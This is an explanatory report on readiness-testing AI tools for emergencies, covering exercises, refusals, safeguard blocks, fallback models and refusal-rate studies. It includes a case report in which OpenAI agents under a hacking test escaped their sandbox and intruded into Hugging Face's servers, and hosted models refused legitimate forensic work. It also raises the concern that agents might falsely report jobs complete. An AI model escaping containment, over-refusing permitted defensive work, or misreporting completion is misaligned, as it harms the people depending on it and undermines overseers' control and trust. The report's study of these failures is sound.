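# Testing AI tools before an emergency: readiness, refusals and what exercises can show

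## What has to work when an AI tool is used in an emergency

Emergency management is the work of preparing for, responding to and recovering from disasters, disease outbreaks, cyberattacks and similar events. Government offices coordinate much of it, but hospitals, utilities, charities and the security teams of private companies do a large share. Many of these organizations now want to use artificial intelligence (AI) in that work. *AI and the Future of Emergency Management* (Jensen, Riposo and colleagues, 2026), written for the research organization RAND, identified 1,179 AI products that could support emergency work in the United States, although most state and local emergency offices were still in the earliest stages of adopting any. An office that adopts one needs to know beforehand whether it will work in an emergency. A readiness test checks, before an incident, whether a tool, its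 access, its software and its users can do a stated emergency task.

AI tools can help with many different tasks in an emergency. In a cyberattack, a large language model (LLM), a program trained on huge amounts of text to read and write, can go through thousands of log entries, which are computers' records of their own activity, and piece together what the intruder did. At an emergency call centre, speech software can transcribe a caller's words and translate them for a call-taker who does not speak the language. Translation software can translate an evacuation notice into a dozen languages within minutes. After a hurricane, image-recognition software compares satellite pictures taken before and after it and sorts buildings by severity of damage. In an emergency operations centre, where officials coordinate the response, an LLM can draft the situation report, a regular summary of what has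 happened and what responders still need.

In nearly all of these tasks, the AI supplies an input to a larger process. Jensen and colleagues found that most products deliver a forecast, a risk score, a transcript or a draft, while people or simple fixed rules still issue orders and send alerts. Testing the AI alone therefore covers only part of what has to work.

### The chain of dependencies

Suppose a county emergency office has to send a flood warning in Vietnamese at two in the morning. For an AI tool to help, five things have to work: access to the tool, the model and its safeguards, the software around the model, the staff, and the decision that uses the output.

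**Access.** The duty officer needs a working account, a contract that covers this use, a network connection, and enough computing power at the other end. Much of this depends on where the model runs. A hosted model runs on a provider's computers, and customers reach it over a network. This spares the county the cost of hardware and specialists, but the county then depends on the provider's network, capacity and rules. With an open-weight model, an organization can download the parameters (the numbers set by training) and run the model on its own machines. The model can keep working when the internet is down, and sensitive data can stay in the building, but someone has to buy and maintain the machines.

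Jensen and colleagues found that companies deliver 88% of emergency products as cloud services, that 78% stop working without a continuous connection, and that only 10% can work fully offline. These figures are approximate because the researchers relied almost entirely on public material and inferred some of the connectivity requirements. They also point out that the vendor's servers may be down or overloaded even when the county's own internet is fine, a dependency that buyers rarely see. A provider can also cut off access deliberately. OpenAI writes in *Cybersecurity checks*, a page for developers, that its monitoring of its cybersecurity models may occasionally flag legitimate defensive work. After enough suspicious activity, OpenAI may suspend access for a whole organization if that organization has not tagged its requests by user.

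**The model and its safeguards.** The model has to be good enough at the task, which here means good enough at Vietnamese. It also has to be permitted to do the task and not refuse it. Requests involving a flood warning will rarely be refused or prohibited, but those involving attack logs or a dangerous virus may well be.

An LLM depends on the software around it. It has no access to the current level of the river until someone connects it to the data feeds. Someone must also write the prompts (the standing instructions sent to the model with each request) and set the permissions that determine which files and systems it can reach. The software also needs to alert someone when a step fails. Setting all this up in advance takes a lot of work. In the RAND survey, 62% of the products require technical integration, and about one in five is an add-on that does nothing without another product.

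Someone on the night shift must know the tool exists, be able to log in, and be able to judge its output. If nobody on duty reads Vietnamese, the office needs another way to check the text. Outside help may be hard to find at night, since 68% of the companies in the survey do not advertise 24-hour technical support.

**The decision.** An official has to approve the warning while people still have time to act on it. A correct translation that arrives after the road has flooded is a failure, even if the model would score well on it.

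The whole chain needs testing because links that each look reliable can still fail often in combination. If each of the five links works 95% of the time, and they fail independently, all five work together about 77% of the time (0.95⁵), so nearly one attempt in four ends without a usable result. Disasters also strain several links at once. The same storm can cut the network, multiply requests and keep staff at home, so reliability figures from quiet days are too high for all of these links.

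### Refusals, blocks, weaker models and partial answers

The second link can fail in several ways that a hurried user may confuse, and the remedies differ.

A refusal occurs when the model itself declines all or part of a request. Refusals come from training. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* describes training a model to refuse clearly malicious requests, and treats this separately from the automated monitors that watch for suspicious use. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied how models answered students who were defending computer networks in a competition. It distinguishes a hard refusal, a flat "I can't help with that", from a soft refusal, which deflects, for instance by advising the user to consult a professional. Either way, the user gets a polite reply instead of the work they asked for. Open-weight models can also refuse, because they keep the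 effects of their training, and the one in the study turned down some of the students' requests.

A person can reword the question, though this takes a few minutes. An AI agent, a program that uses a model to work through many steps on its own, may not be able to do this. Campbell and colleagues argue that an agent could fail silently and report the job as complete. Their concern is based on reasoning, since they tested only single exchanges with models from 2024 and did not test agents.

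A safeguard block occurs when a separate filter stops an exchange, whatever the model itself would have done. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes its filters in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* as smaller AI systems that detect when a user asks for a restricted task or when the model produces something harmful. According to the company's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the filters check files, search results and material from connected programs as well as the user's latest message, so an analyst who asks an innocent question can be blocked because of an attached log file. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) explain in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* that sending the same request again will not help, because the content that set off the filter is still in the conversation.

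What an officer sees when a request is blocked depends on the software between the officer and the model. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Refusals and fallback*, a blocked request returns a normal, successful response with a code marking it as a refusal, and sometimes with no text. A program that checks only for errors will treat this as an answer and may show the officer an empty box. The same problem can occur in batch jobs, in which software submits many requests together. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* states that a refused item in a batch counts as "succeeded". OpenAI's system returns an error instead.

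A false refusal is a refusal or block that stops a legitimate request. When Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model, it reported that the safeguards trigger in under 5% of sessions on average and sometimes catch harmless requests. That average covers all kinds of customers, so it is a poor guide to how often the safeguards would trigger for a security team that spends the whole session on attack code.

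Some providers route a blocked request to a weaker model instead of simply stopping it. In Anthropic's own apps, Fable 5 users see a notice and a label naming the model that answered, and the conversation stays on the weaker model until they switch back. Customers who build their own software must set up this routing themselves, and their staff will see a label only if the software displays one. Under time pressure, staff can easily overlook the switch because they still get a complete answer. That answer may be good, but it comes from a model the organization may never have tested.

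Anthropic calls this routing a "fallback". In emergency planning, the word refers more broadly to the second tool or manual procedure that takes over when the first choice fails for any reason. Anthropic, by contrast, retries a request on the second model only after a safety filter has declined it, and passes overload and server errors straight to the customer. If the second model is overloaded, the customer gets the original refusal.

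A partial answer is perhaps the hardest of these failures to notice. A filter can stop a response partway through, and Anthropic tells developers to treat the text already received as incomplete and discard it. But a reader could easily mistake half a list of infected servers for the full list. A model can also finish its answer but give only general guidance that avoids any detail a person could act on, which Campbell and colleagues call degraded assistance.

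### How emergency managers prepare and rehearse

Much of the vocabulary that emergency managers have long used for unreliable supplies and equipment also applies to AI tools. Pre-positioning means placing supplies, contracts, access or equipment where they will be needed before an emergency begins. For an AI tool, this could mean signing a contract, approving accounts for the night shift, or installing a model on the organization's own machines. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) recommends the last of these, after hosted models blocked the company's investigation of a break-in.

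An exercise is a planned rehearsal of an emergency response. Exercise staff drive it with injects, which are events or messages that make the participants respond, such as a report that a bridge has closed. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) defines the main types in *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)* (2020). The right-hand column applies them to the county's flood warning.

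| Exercise | What happens | With the translation tool |
|---|---|---|
| Tabletop | Participants talk through a scenario with a facilitator | Staff say who would log in, who would check the Vietnamese and who would approve it |
| Drill | One organization carries out a single function and measures the result against a standard | The duty officer produces a checked translation within a set time |
| Functional exercise | Staff manage a simulated event in real time; crews and vehicles usually do not move | The officer does the same while calls come in and the river forecast changes |
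| Full-scale exercise | Several agencies respond in real time with real people and equipment | The warning goes through the real approval steps while crews prepare an evacuation |

The types of exercise build on one another. In FEMA's *Types of Training and Exercises*, for example, a drill perfects one small part of a damage assessment programme before a larger exercise tests several parts together. An after-action review follows an exercise or a real incident. It is a structured examination of what happened and why, and it produces a list of corrections.

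According to *The role of emergency preparedness exercises* (Skryabina, Betts and colleagues, 2020), exercises help individuals learn the plans by practising them and help the organization find gaps in its planning, training and resources. These two purposes call for different designs. For training, it makes sense to announce the date, pause for questions, give hints and let people try again. FEMA wants participants in a tabletop exercise reminded that they are deciding in a "no-fault environment". All of that spoils a measurement of readiness, for which the organization needs the people who would really be on shift, the real accounts, the live model, a standard it set beforehand, and no help from the organizers.

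Problems arise when one event has to serve as both training and a test. If the officer's password has expired and the organizer quietly supplies a new one, everybody gets to practice, but the organization loses the most useful finding of the day. FEMA's description of the drill allows for both validating a procedure and training people on new equipment, so a report that a drill "went well" means little unless readers know which purpose the organizers had in mind. The amount of pressure also matters. Skryabina and colleagues cite earlier work in which exercises under realistic pressure revealed errors that discussions and normal practice had missed.

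### From a passed test to the real event

Predictive validity is how well performance in a test or exercise predicts performance in real incidents. A driving test has it if people who pass with few mistakes have fewer crashes than people who barely pass. To establish it for a readiness test, researchers would have to score many organizations, wait for incidents, and see whether the high scorers handled them better.

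It is difficult to check whether test results predict performance in a real emergency. Major incidents are rare and come without notice, and Skryabina and colleagues found little empirical evidence on how exercises affect the response to real ones. Organizations also fix, or should fix, the problems a test exposes, and after those repairs a bad result may no longer predict performance.

Another problem with testing AI tools is that they keep changing. On August 6, 2026, Anthropic updated the biology filter on Fable 5 in its own apps and platform, with the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft to follow. A hospital that had tested its outbreak questions in July would have had to test them again, and for a while the results could have depended on which company's cloud it used. English hospitals, by comparison, must hold a tabletop exercise every year and a major live exercise every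 three years.

Passing an exercise shows that particular people, using a particular account and version of the model, finished the task on a particular day. The organization still has to judge how far that result applies to a real emergency.

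## A case report: the Hugging Face investigation of July 2026

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, investigated a break-in to its own systems. OpenAI models undergoing a test of their hacking ability had escaped the test environment and intruded into the servers that run Hugging Face's live service. The security team did not yet know who was behind the intrusion, but it had a record of many thousands of automated commands. The team turned to AI tools to work out what those commands had done, but the first tools it tried refused much of the work.

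Most public information about the response comes from Hugging Face itself, which published a short disclosure on July 16 and a much longer technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on July 27. The timeline covers how the intruder got in and how the team investigated.

### From the first signals to a working model

Hugging Face was already using an LLM to watch for intruders by sorting through records from its servers and security programs and separating real warnings from noise. According to Hugging Face, this is how the break-in first came to light. But the warning did not reach people as it should have, and two accounts differ on why. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by an IT firm, reports that several security tools produced signals during the attack, but that the signals were not connected and the alert never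 got the severity rating it deserved. Tech Trenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack*, a commentary on the case, says the AI system did connect the signals, but the alert did not go to the on-call team.

The timing probably made things worse, because about two thirds of the intruder's recorded actions, by noze's daily counts, fell on the weekend of July 11 and 12. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages a responder within minutes on any day.

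In this first failure, the detection model picked up signs of trouble, but the software around it did not alert anyone. Refusals played no part. The system might well have passed a readiness test that only checked whether the model could spot an intrusion in a log. A test on a Sunday that timed how long a person took to respond would have been more likely to expose the fault.

The last recorded action came at 14:14 UTC on Monday, July 13, after the team had cut network access. By then the investigators had an unusually good source, logs that the intruder had left on an outside server. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the part of the timeline that says the team retrieved these logs while acting to stop the intrusion, then matched them against Hugging Face's own records. An animated replay that Hugging Face published with the timeline shows a total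 of 17,613 actions, which would take one person more than seven working weeks to review at one minute each.

The team needed this log to work out the order of events, list the credentials (passwords, keys and tokens) that the intruder had touched, and find signs of the intrusion to search for on other machines. They also had to separate real damage from decoys. Rob T. Lee, in a commentary for the security training company SANS, describes events mixed with the AI agents' monologues, and test code that responders could not tell apart from real rootkits, which are programs that hide an intruder's presence.

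The investigators first sent this material to hosted models. Hugging Face said in its July 16 disclosure that the analysis required submitting large volumes of real attack commands, which the providers' safety guardrails blocked because they could not tell an incident responder from an attacker. The disclosure did not name the models, but *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026), published in *Fortune*, reported that the timeline identified them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work". According to noze, the safeguards treated taking an attack program apart the same way as launching one.

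"A large part" suggests that some requests went through, but neither Forlini nor noze reports how many failed or which kinds succeeded. They also leave unclear whether the models declined the requests or separate filters stopped them. The word "blocked" in the first account suggests filters, while "refused" in the second could mean either. The difference matters for planning because rewording a request may get past a model's refusal but does little against a filter that reacts to the attack commands, which are themselves the evidence.

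Others also broadened the story when they retold it. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit that publishes security guidance, wrote in a press release that "leading Western AI models" had refused to analyse the attack code. The models that Forlini and noze name all come from one company. Hugging Face's first disclosure refers to "providers", so the team may have tried other companies' models, but the case is weak evidence about hosted models in general.

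The team then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on Hugging Face's own machines. They used a quantized version, which stores the model's parameters at lower precision to save memory. It helped them decode most of the intruder's scrambled messages and build a tool for browsing the log. The switch also kept the stolen credentials inside the company.

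A simple search of the logs had found only a quarter of the exposed secrets that the investigators eventually recovered once they decoded the messages. This figure compares decoded logs with undecoded ones, so it does not show how GLM-5.2 compares with another model or with a skilled analyst who had worked out the same code by hand.

Hugging Face says that its AI-driven analysis took hours and estimates that such work would usually take days, but nobody ran the slower method alongside it to check. The accounts do not give an error rate for GLM-5.2's work, although matching the actions against the platform's own records would have caught some mistakes.

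### The advice that followed

Hugging Face advised having an in-house model "vetted and ready before an incident" to avoid being locked out by safeguards and to keep sensitive data inside the organization. The company added that "this is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and that it was sharing its experience with the providers. The filter that hindered its investigation may also stop an attacker from getting help with the same code, and Hugging Face did not claim to know how to weigh that benefit against the harm to defenders.

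The security profession took up the advice quickly. On July 23 the Cloud Security Alliance held an online meeting about the incident for nearly 700 chief information security officers, the executives responsible for an organization's computer security. Four days later it published its *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), whose recommendations on AI tools cover much of what a readiness test covers.

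The first is to reserve capacity in advance. Many companies pay an incident-response firm a retainer so that specialists are available when needed, and the Cloud Security Alliance recommends treating a vetted open-weight model the same way. It says organizations should confirm within a month that AI models, including a tested open-weight fallback, can analyse malicious code during a live response. Within a quarter, they should run a tabletop exercise in which a model refuses forensic work. Other suggested exercise events include several simultaneous breaches and an AI system that uses up its usage allowance, which could leave a team without a tool even if no filter blocks a request.

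A tabletop exercise and a live check will find different faults here. In a tabletop exercise, staff can agree to switch to the second model if the first refuses. They would need a live check with real malicious code to find out whether the first model refuses at all, whether the second is too slow on a log of this size, or whether only one engineer has the password. An organization with time for only one of the two learns more from the live check.

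Lee is stricter in a commentary for SANS: "An exception process is not a fallback; a tested model is." An exception process lets a customer ask a provider to relax its safeguards for them. Lee's point is easy to accept if the customer has to apply in the middle of an incident. It is weaker if the customer got approval months earlier and has already tried the model on real attack code under that approval, because that model has been tested too.

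In *When Frontier Models Say No*, also for SANS, Mari DeGrazia recommends local models for forensic work but advises investigators not to rely on them alone. She writes that hosted models are usually the best available and that many workflows can switch between hosted and local ones. noze recommends that the response plan name the model to use when the usual one refuses, and that somebody test it beforehand. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* gives the broadest warning, which is not to assume that incident-response tools will work on real attack material. Teams tend to test their tools on harmless samples, which safety filters let through, so the tests can miss refusals that real attack material would trigger.

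### How far one case supports the advice

The agreement among these sources is weaker evidence than it appears because they are not independent. The Cloud Security Alliance relied on a first-hand account from the Hugging Face team and on public statements by the two companies. Lee discloses that he helped write the Alliance's post-mortem and notes that the team that experienced the incident reviewed it. DeGrazia worked from the July 16 disclosure. Hundreds of security chiefs may have found the account convincing, and their judgement has some value, but they all assessed the same testimony.

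Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, assessed the incident independently and took no payment from OpenAI. Its assessment concentrates on the behaviour of the AI agents between July 7 and 13, so it does not check Hugging Face's account of its own response. When noze reviewed the timeline, it listed independent forensic confirmation among the questions still open.

Some of the people drawing the lesson also stand to gain from it. Hugging Face's business depends on people using open models, and its employee Jeff Boudier published a guide to hosting one for cyber defence, *Be Ready Before the Attack* (2026), within four days of the disclosure. DeGrazia teaches a course on local models in forensics. But Hugging Face admitted that its own alerting had failed, and it defended the existence of the safeguards that had obstructed it. Its account also fits what Anthropic admits about its own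 filters, so there is little reason to doubt that the refusals happened.

The harm done by the refusals is much harder to establish. The comparison of hours with days is between AI analysis and manual work. To measure the harm, we would need to know how long the team spent on the hosted models before giving up, and how long it took to get GLM-5.2 running. The disclosure gives neither figure, and neither do Forlini, noze or Lee. Tech Trenches writes that the team spent four days reconstructing the breach, which is hard to reconcile with "hours" and may confuse the reconstruction with the length of the intrusion.

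The published dates set an upper limit on the delay caused by refusals. On Thursday, July 16, Hugging Face wrote that the detection had happened "earlier this week" and that it had already done the analysis with GLM-5.2. The failed attempts, the switch and the first full analysis must all have fitted into about four days, along with the rest of the emergency work. The delay due to refusals was only part of that time and could have been as short as an afternoon.

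This delay probably did not give the intruder much extra time. The team was already acting to stop the intrusion when it retrieved the logs from the outside server, so it could not have started analysing them earlier. It may have tried the hosted models on its own server records before then, but nothing in the public accounts suggests that the team waited for an AI model's answer before containing the intrusion.

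The team ended the break-in with conventional measures. It cut network access, closed the flaw, revoked credentials and replaced the affected machines. Lee reports that the team rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies because it could not reliably tell leftover test code from real malicious programs. Rebuilding takes a lot of work, but it does not require knowing exactly what an intruder did to each machine. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, the response that worked combined AI-assisted reconstruction with large-scale credential replacement and rebuilding systems from fixed templates.

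OpenAI's account supports this. In its technical report, OpenAI dates the compromise of Hugging Face's production systems to July 11–13 and its own discovery of suspicious activity to July 19. The next day it contacted Hugging Face, which had shut the intruder out a week earlier without anyone telling it who the intruder was. OpenAI raised credentials it had found during its investigation, but Hugging Face had already revoked them, according to a timeline that the programmer Simon Willison compiled from an OpenAI video.

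The analysis still matters. An organization that does not know which credentials an intruder took may fail to revoke one and suffer a second break-in. It also has to tell customers whether anyone read their data. In its first disclosure, Hugging Face was still assessing whether the break-in had affected customer data. It later reported that the intruder had opened five datasets connected with the hacking test and no other customer content. A long delay in this work could be expensive, particularly for a hospital or a bank. But the damage would come from late or incomplete answers, and a team could reduce it by revoking credentials widely before it finishes listing the stolen ones, as Hugging Face began to do.

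The advice to run a model in-house is harder to follow than Hugging Face's experience suggests. Tech Trenches points out that hosting models is the company's business. It has the specialized processors and employs engineers who routinely set up models, so it could improvise a replacement during an emergency. A town council or a regional hospital could not do the same. For most organizations, Tech Trenches considers the hardware a smaller problem than connecting the model to their logs, alerts and user accounts so that on-call staff can use it at night.

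The advice to arrange a fallback early holds up well, because an organization that cannot improvise has more reason to prepare. The fallback could be an open-weight model on its own machines, but a vetted account with a provider, a second hosted model, or a contract with a forensic firm that runs its own model might also work. Hugging Face's experience does not show which is best, because the public accounts do not describe the team trying the alternatives under the same conditions.

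This case is also not enough to estimate how often investigators meet such refusals. A team whose hosted model analysed its logs without refusing has no reason to publish that, so the cases that become known will tend to be the bad ones. Even if somebody had picked Hugging Face at random from all the companies investigating break-ins that month, one failure in one attempt would be weak evidence of the rate. If only one investigation in forty ran into serious refusals, a random pick would still find one 2.5% of the time. Estimating the rate requires many requests, sent to several models under known conditions.

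One case is enough, however, to show that a security chief cannot assume a leading hosted model will help a legitimate company investigate its own break-in. A refusal can come in the middle of the work, even for a team with plenty of technical skill. This justifies a cheap test in which staff send the logs of an old attack to the model, through the account they would use in an emergency, and check the response. It does not by itself justify buying a rack of processors, since that decision depends on how likely a refusal is and how much damage the delay would do.

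The next team in this position could supply some of the missing evidence with almost no extra work by recording when it sent the first request, when it gave up on the first model and when it got the first usable answer from the second. It should also keep the refused requests, with the exact model version and account type, so that it can resend them after the emergency.

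## Measuring refusals on legitimate emergency work

Hugging Face's experience doesn't show how often other teams would have the same trouble. Campbell and colleagues tried to measure this for cyber defence by scoring the answers to 2,390 legitimate requests. There seems to be no similar study for most other kinds of emergency.

### Requests from a student competition

The requests come from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, a contest in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional hackers. The models tested were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta.

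The models refused 291 requests, or 12.2%. Claude refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 6.6%. Refusal rates varied more between tasks than between models. They were 43.8% for system hardening (changing a machine's settings to make it harder to break into), 34.3% for malware analysis, 22.7% for vulnerability assessment and 18.9% for incident response. The models refused no log analysis requests. That result would have misled Hugging Face, whose logs were full of real attack commands.

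Campbell and colleagues also searched the requests for eleven words that attackers and defenders both use, among them "exploit", "payload" and "shell". The models refused 30.5% of requests containing one of these words and 11.2% of the rest. They also refused more often when students claimed authorization by mentioning that they were on the defending team or in a sanctioned competition (21.8%, against 11.6% otherwise). They refused 50% of requests that contained both one of the eleven words and a claim of authorization.

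Some of these figures are weaker evidence than they appear. The 2.72 figure compares two groups of different requests, although the paper calls the neutral ones "semantically equivalent", and students who wrote "exploit" may have been asking for riskier things. The percentages imply that only about 120 of the 2,390 requests contained any of the eleven words and that only about ten of those also claimed authorization, so the 50% represents about five refusals.

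The authorization result has somewhat better support. When Campbell and colleagues rewrote requests to remove the claim of authorization, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Chance may explain part of the fall, because a model can answer the same request differently each time and the paper reports no rerun of the original wording. The proposed explanation, which is plausible, is that models may have learned to treat the claim as a warning sign because attackers often pretend to be authorized testers. A response team therefore cannot assume that explaining who it is will help. *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026), a summary of the work, adds that models seemed somewhat more willing to help when a defender described damage already under way, but gives no figure.

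Anyone who builds a refusal test must also choose how to score it. Here, a program searched each answer for stock phrases. Some were plain refusals, such as "I'm unable to". Others were warnings, such as "potentially malicious", which might appear in a helpful answer about a suspicious file, so the malware figure is probably too high. The program would also miss vague answers that contain none of the phrases.

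Three of the authors checked 200 answers by hand. The program had labeled 50% of them refusals, the readers labeled 35% refusals, and the two labels matched on 80% of the answers. This implies that about 35 of the program's 100 refusals were not refusals and that it missed about five real ones among the other 100. The check does not quite support Campbell and colleagues' conclusion that their rates are upper bounds. If the same error rates held across all 2,390 answers, the program would have wrongly counted about 100 refusals and missed about 100 others, so the total would stay near 12%. The estimate of missed refusals rests on only about five answers, but errors on this scale could easily distort the comparisons between tasks.

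Anthropic and OpenAI have since replaced their 2024 models several times. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) was already testing Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 in May 2026, and both companies have released newer models since. Llama 3.3 also lags behind the leading models, although anyone who downloaded it can still run it. A security team should not use the 2024 rates to predict what its current model will do, or assume that newer models refuse less.

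### Judging a request by its content

Campbell and colleagues want models to consider the user's intent and authorization. In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (February 2026), Linder, Segal and colleagues say they think this is unreliable because attackers can state any purpose they like. They would judge a request by its content.

In one example, two requests with different opening words asked for the same actions, which were to search an organization's cloud storage for files that look like passwords, copy them, and delete the activity logs. Three leading models refused one version and carried out the other. The experts who rated the request found little defensive value in it and thought legitimate users would seldom make it, so this isn't a clear case of false refusal, and a cautious policy would refuse both versions.

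The framework rates each request on five scales:

- **Offensive contribution** is the share of an attack that the answer would complete. Scanning a program for common weaknesses contributes little, writing code to exploit them contributes much more, and finding targets and attacking them is close to the whole job.
- **Offensive risk** is the expected harm if the user is an attacker, from negligible to catastrophic.
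- **Technical complexity** is the expertise that the answer supplies, from none to that of a specialist with ten or more years' experience.
- **Defensive benefit** is how far the answer could improve the user's security.
- **Expected legitimate use** is how often ordinary defenders make such a request.

An organization can then set its own rule. The strictest example in the paper allows only requests with low offensive risk and at least moderate defensive benefit.

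The scales depend on expert judgement, and Linder and colleagues acknowledge that experts disagree, especially about how common a request is. The framework is also applied to each request separately, so it can miss an attack spread over many requests. It is designed for setting policy and illustrated with one striking pair of examples, so it gives no refusal rate. Its main use in testing is to sort the results. The organization should tell the provider if a model refuses a common, low-risk request with a large defensive benefit, and should plan another way to do the task if the refused request scores badly on all of these scales.

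### Measurements outside cybersecurity

In the best-designed study, Weidener and colleagues at the company Applied Scientific Intelligence wrote 141 requests about designing proteins by computer. The requests form 47 sets of three. Each set applies the same task to a harmless human protein, a protein from a dangerous germ, and either a toxin or a protein from a tightly regulated germ. The researchers sent each request five times to each of 19 models. They also wrote 15 control requests with a plainly harmful aim, which a model should refuse.

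| Model | Refused requests about harmless proteins | Refused harmful controls |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 96.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 100% |
| GLM-5 | 0.4% | 73.3% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.4% | 1.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 1.3% |

The false refusal rate more than doubled between Claude Opus 4.6 and the next version, so a hospital or laboratory that had approved Opus 4.6 after a test could not have relied on that test after upgrading. Weidener and colleagues attribute Anthropic's rates to its whole service, including filters, because nearly all the refusals cited safety policy and followed a few standard patterns. Their data cannot separate the model's own refusals from blocks by safeguards.

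Analysts investigating an outbreak are less likely to ask for a protein design than for a program that compares the genes of samples from different patients. The study includes some requests for scripts of this general kind. Anthropic's models refused 35% of the scripting requests about dangerous germs in the middle group, compared with 100% of requests for every other task in that group. GPT-5.5 showed the opposite pattern, refusing 97% of all scripting requests, including those about harmless proteins. Even within biology, a refusal rate measured on one task may not predict the rate on another.

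Researchers have tested safety filters on medical questions, but they do not seem to have measured the filters' effect in an emergency department. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) reports that two filters, Llama-Guard and ShieldGemma, each blocked more than 98% of harmful medical questions. Llama-Guard also blocked 6.4% of harmless clinical questions, and ShieldGemma blocked 1.3%. *OpenMTB-Audit* (2026) mentions two earlier test sets, CARES and Health-ORSC-Bench, used to detect unnecessary refusals of health questions.

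A refusal can also come from the software that a hospital builds or buys. *Aletheia* (2026) describes a diagnostic tool for clinics with poor internet access, in which a separate program screens each question before the model receives it. The program refuses all requests for drug doses, because a wrong dose for a newborn could kill. It blocks a question only when it detects both a request and a hazard, so a case history that merely mentions a dose still gets through. In a small trial, it handled all 21 test questions as its designers intended. A doctor who needs a dose at night will still get no answer from the tool, even if the model would have given one.

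Suicidal crisis is the only area outside cybersecurity where researchers have tested messages close to those an emergency service receives. *Risk and Refusal* (Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models more than 3,000 social media posts about suicide or self-harm. Its measure of refusal includes answers that only refer the person elsewhere or offer generic words without engaging. By this measure, Phi-4-mini, a small open-weight model, refused 21–28% of the posts, Llama-3.1-8B refused 10–19%, and most of the others refused almost none.

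A model that refuses less often can still give more unsafe answers. When Goel and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B labels describing the suicidal themes in each Reddit post, its refusals fell from 12.9% to 1.2%, but the share of answers with at least one safety problem rose from 55.5% to 71.8%. Gemma-3-27B gave more inaccurate information, including irrelevant or untrustworthy sources of support, when told that a post concerned self-harm. A response protocol written with clinicians worked much better, reducing unsafe answers in 22 of 24 comparisons and lowering refusals in the models that had refused most. Another AI model scored the answers, so the exact rates are uncertain, but a crisis line that measured only refusals would have mistaken the labels for an improvement.

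There appears to be no published measurement of refusals on questions from a hazardous-materials crew, a poison centre or a team investigating an outbreak, and none for emergency medicine as distinct from medicine in general. A poison centre that wants to know its own refusal rate will therefore have to measure it. The closest existing tests are only loosely related to this work. For chemical hazards, *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) describes FORTRESS, which pairs harmful requests with harmless counterparts on subjects that include chemical and radiological weapons. For poisoning, Weidener and colleagues cite an older test on controlled substances, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 73% of questions and a Mistral model tried to answer all of them.

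### What fewer false refusals can cost

A provider that wants fewer false refusals cannot simply tell its model to help defenders, because attackers send the same text. Suppose that a fraction *p* of the people who make a certain request are attackers. Answering does harm *H* when the user is an attacker and brings benefit *B* when the user is legitimate. If the provider cannot tell them apart, answering everyone does more good than harm only when

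(1 − *p*) × *B* > *p* × *H*.

With one attacker in every hundred users, refusal makes sense only if the harm is more than 99 times the benefit. That seems unlikely for help with reading a log, but it is easy to believe for help with making a germ more contagious. Linder and colleagues point out that a small share of cyberattacks causes most of the damage, so a provider may reasonably refuse some requests that nearly always come from honest people. The benefit is small for a student and very large for a hospital whose systems are down, but the provider sees the same words from both. Verifying customers strengthens the case for helping those who pass, because it lowers *p*, the share of attackers among them.

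Campbell and colleagues argue that safeguards burden defenders while attackers use tools that have none. This is partly true, but attackers also want the most capable models. Linder and colleagues cite GTG-1002, an AI-orchestrated espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, as a case where a failure of refusal policy led to real harm.

The biology results suggest that models that refuse fewer harmless requests tend to answer more harmful ones, but that this trade-off can be avoided. Most of the models that almost never refused harmless requests also answered many of the harmful ones, and Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large 3 answered nearly all of them. An emergency office that chose its model by false refusals alone could easily pick one of these. Yet Grok 4.20 refused every harmful request and only 3% of the harmless ones. Opus 4.7's extra refusals brought no measurable benefit, since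 earlier versions had already refused every harmful request in the test. It may be better at resisting disguised requests, but Weidener and colleagues did not test that.

### Building a refusal test

An organization's own past incidents are the best source of test requests. A poison centre could take forty old calls, remove personal details, and ask the model for what the staff needed at the time. The requests should keep alarming details, such as the name of the poison, because those might cause a refusal. Marshall and colleagues vary the length, expertise and tone of their biology questions, and make some of them urgent. An emergency office should do the same, because a tired officer at night writes differently from a planner.

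For some cases, the organization should write two versions of a question that differ only in how alarming they sound. A fire service could ask how far to evacuate people around a chlorine leak at a swimming pool, then around a suspected chlorine attack there. If the model answers only the question about the leak, the service knows which incidents will need its fallback and can report the problem to the provider. The service should not teach crews to describe attacks as accidents. That would evade the safeguard and could produce the wrong advice, because an attacker might have left a second device.

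Each request needs several trials. If a model refuses a request one time in five, a single trial will miss the refusal 80% of the time, and five trials will miss it 33% of the time. (A later section covers how many trials are enough.) The test should also use the real account and the real software, including its standing instructions. When Weidener and colleagues tried four alternative versions of the standing instructions, the refusal rates of three non-Anthropic models changed by 27 to 87 percentage points.

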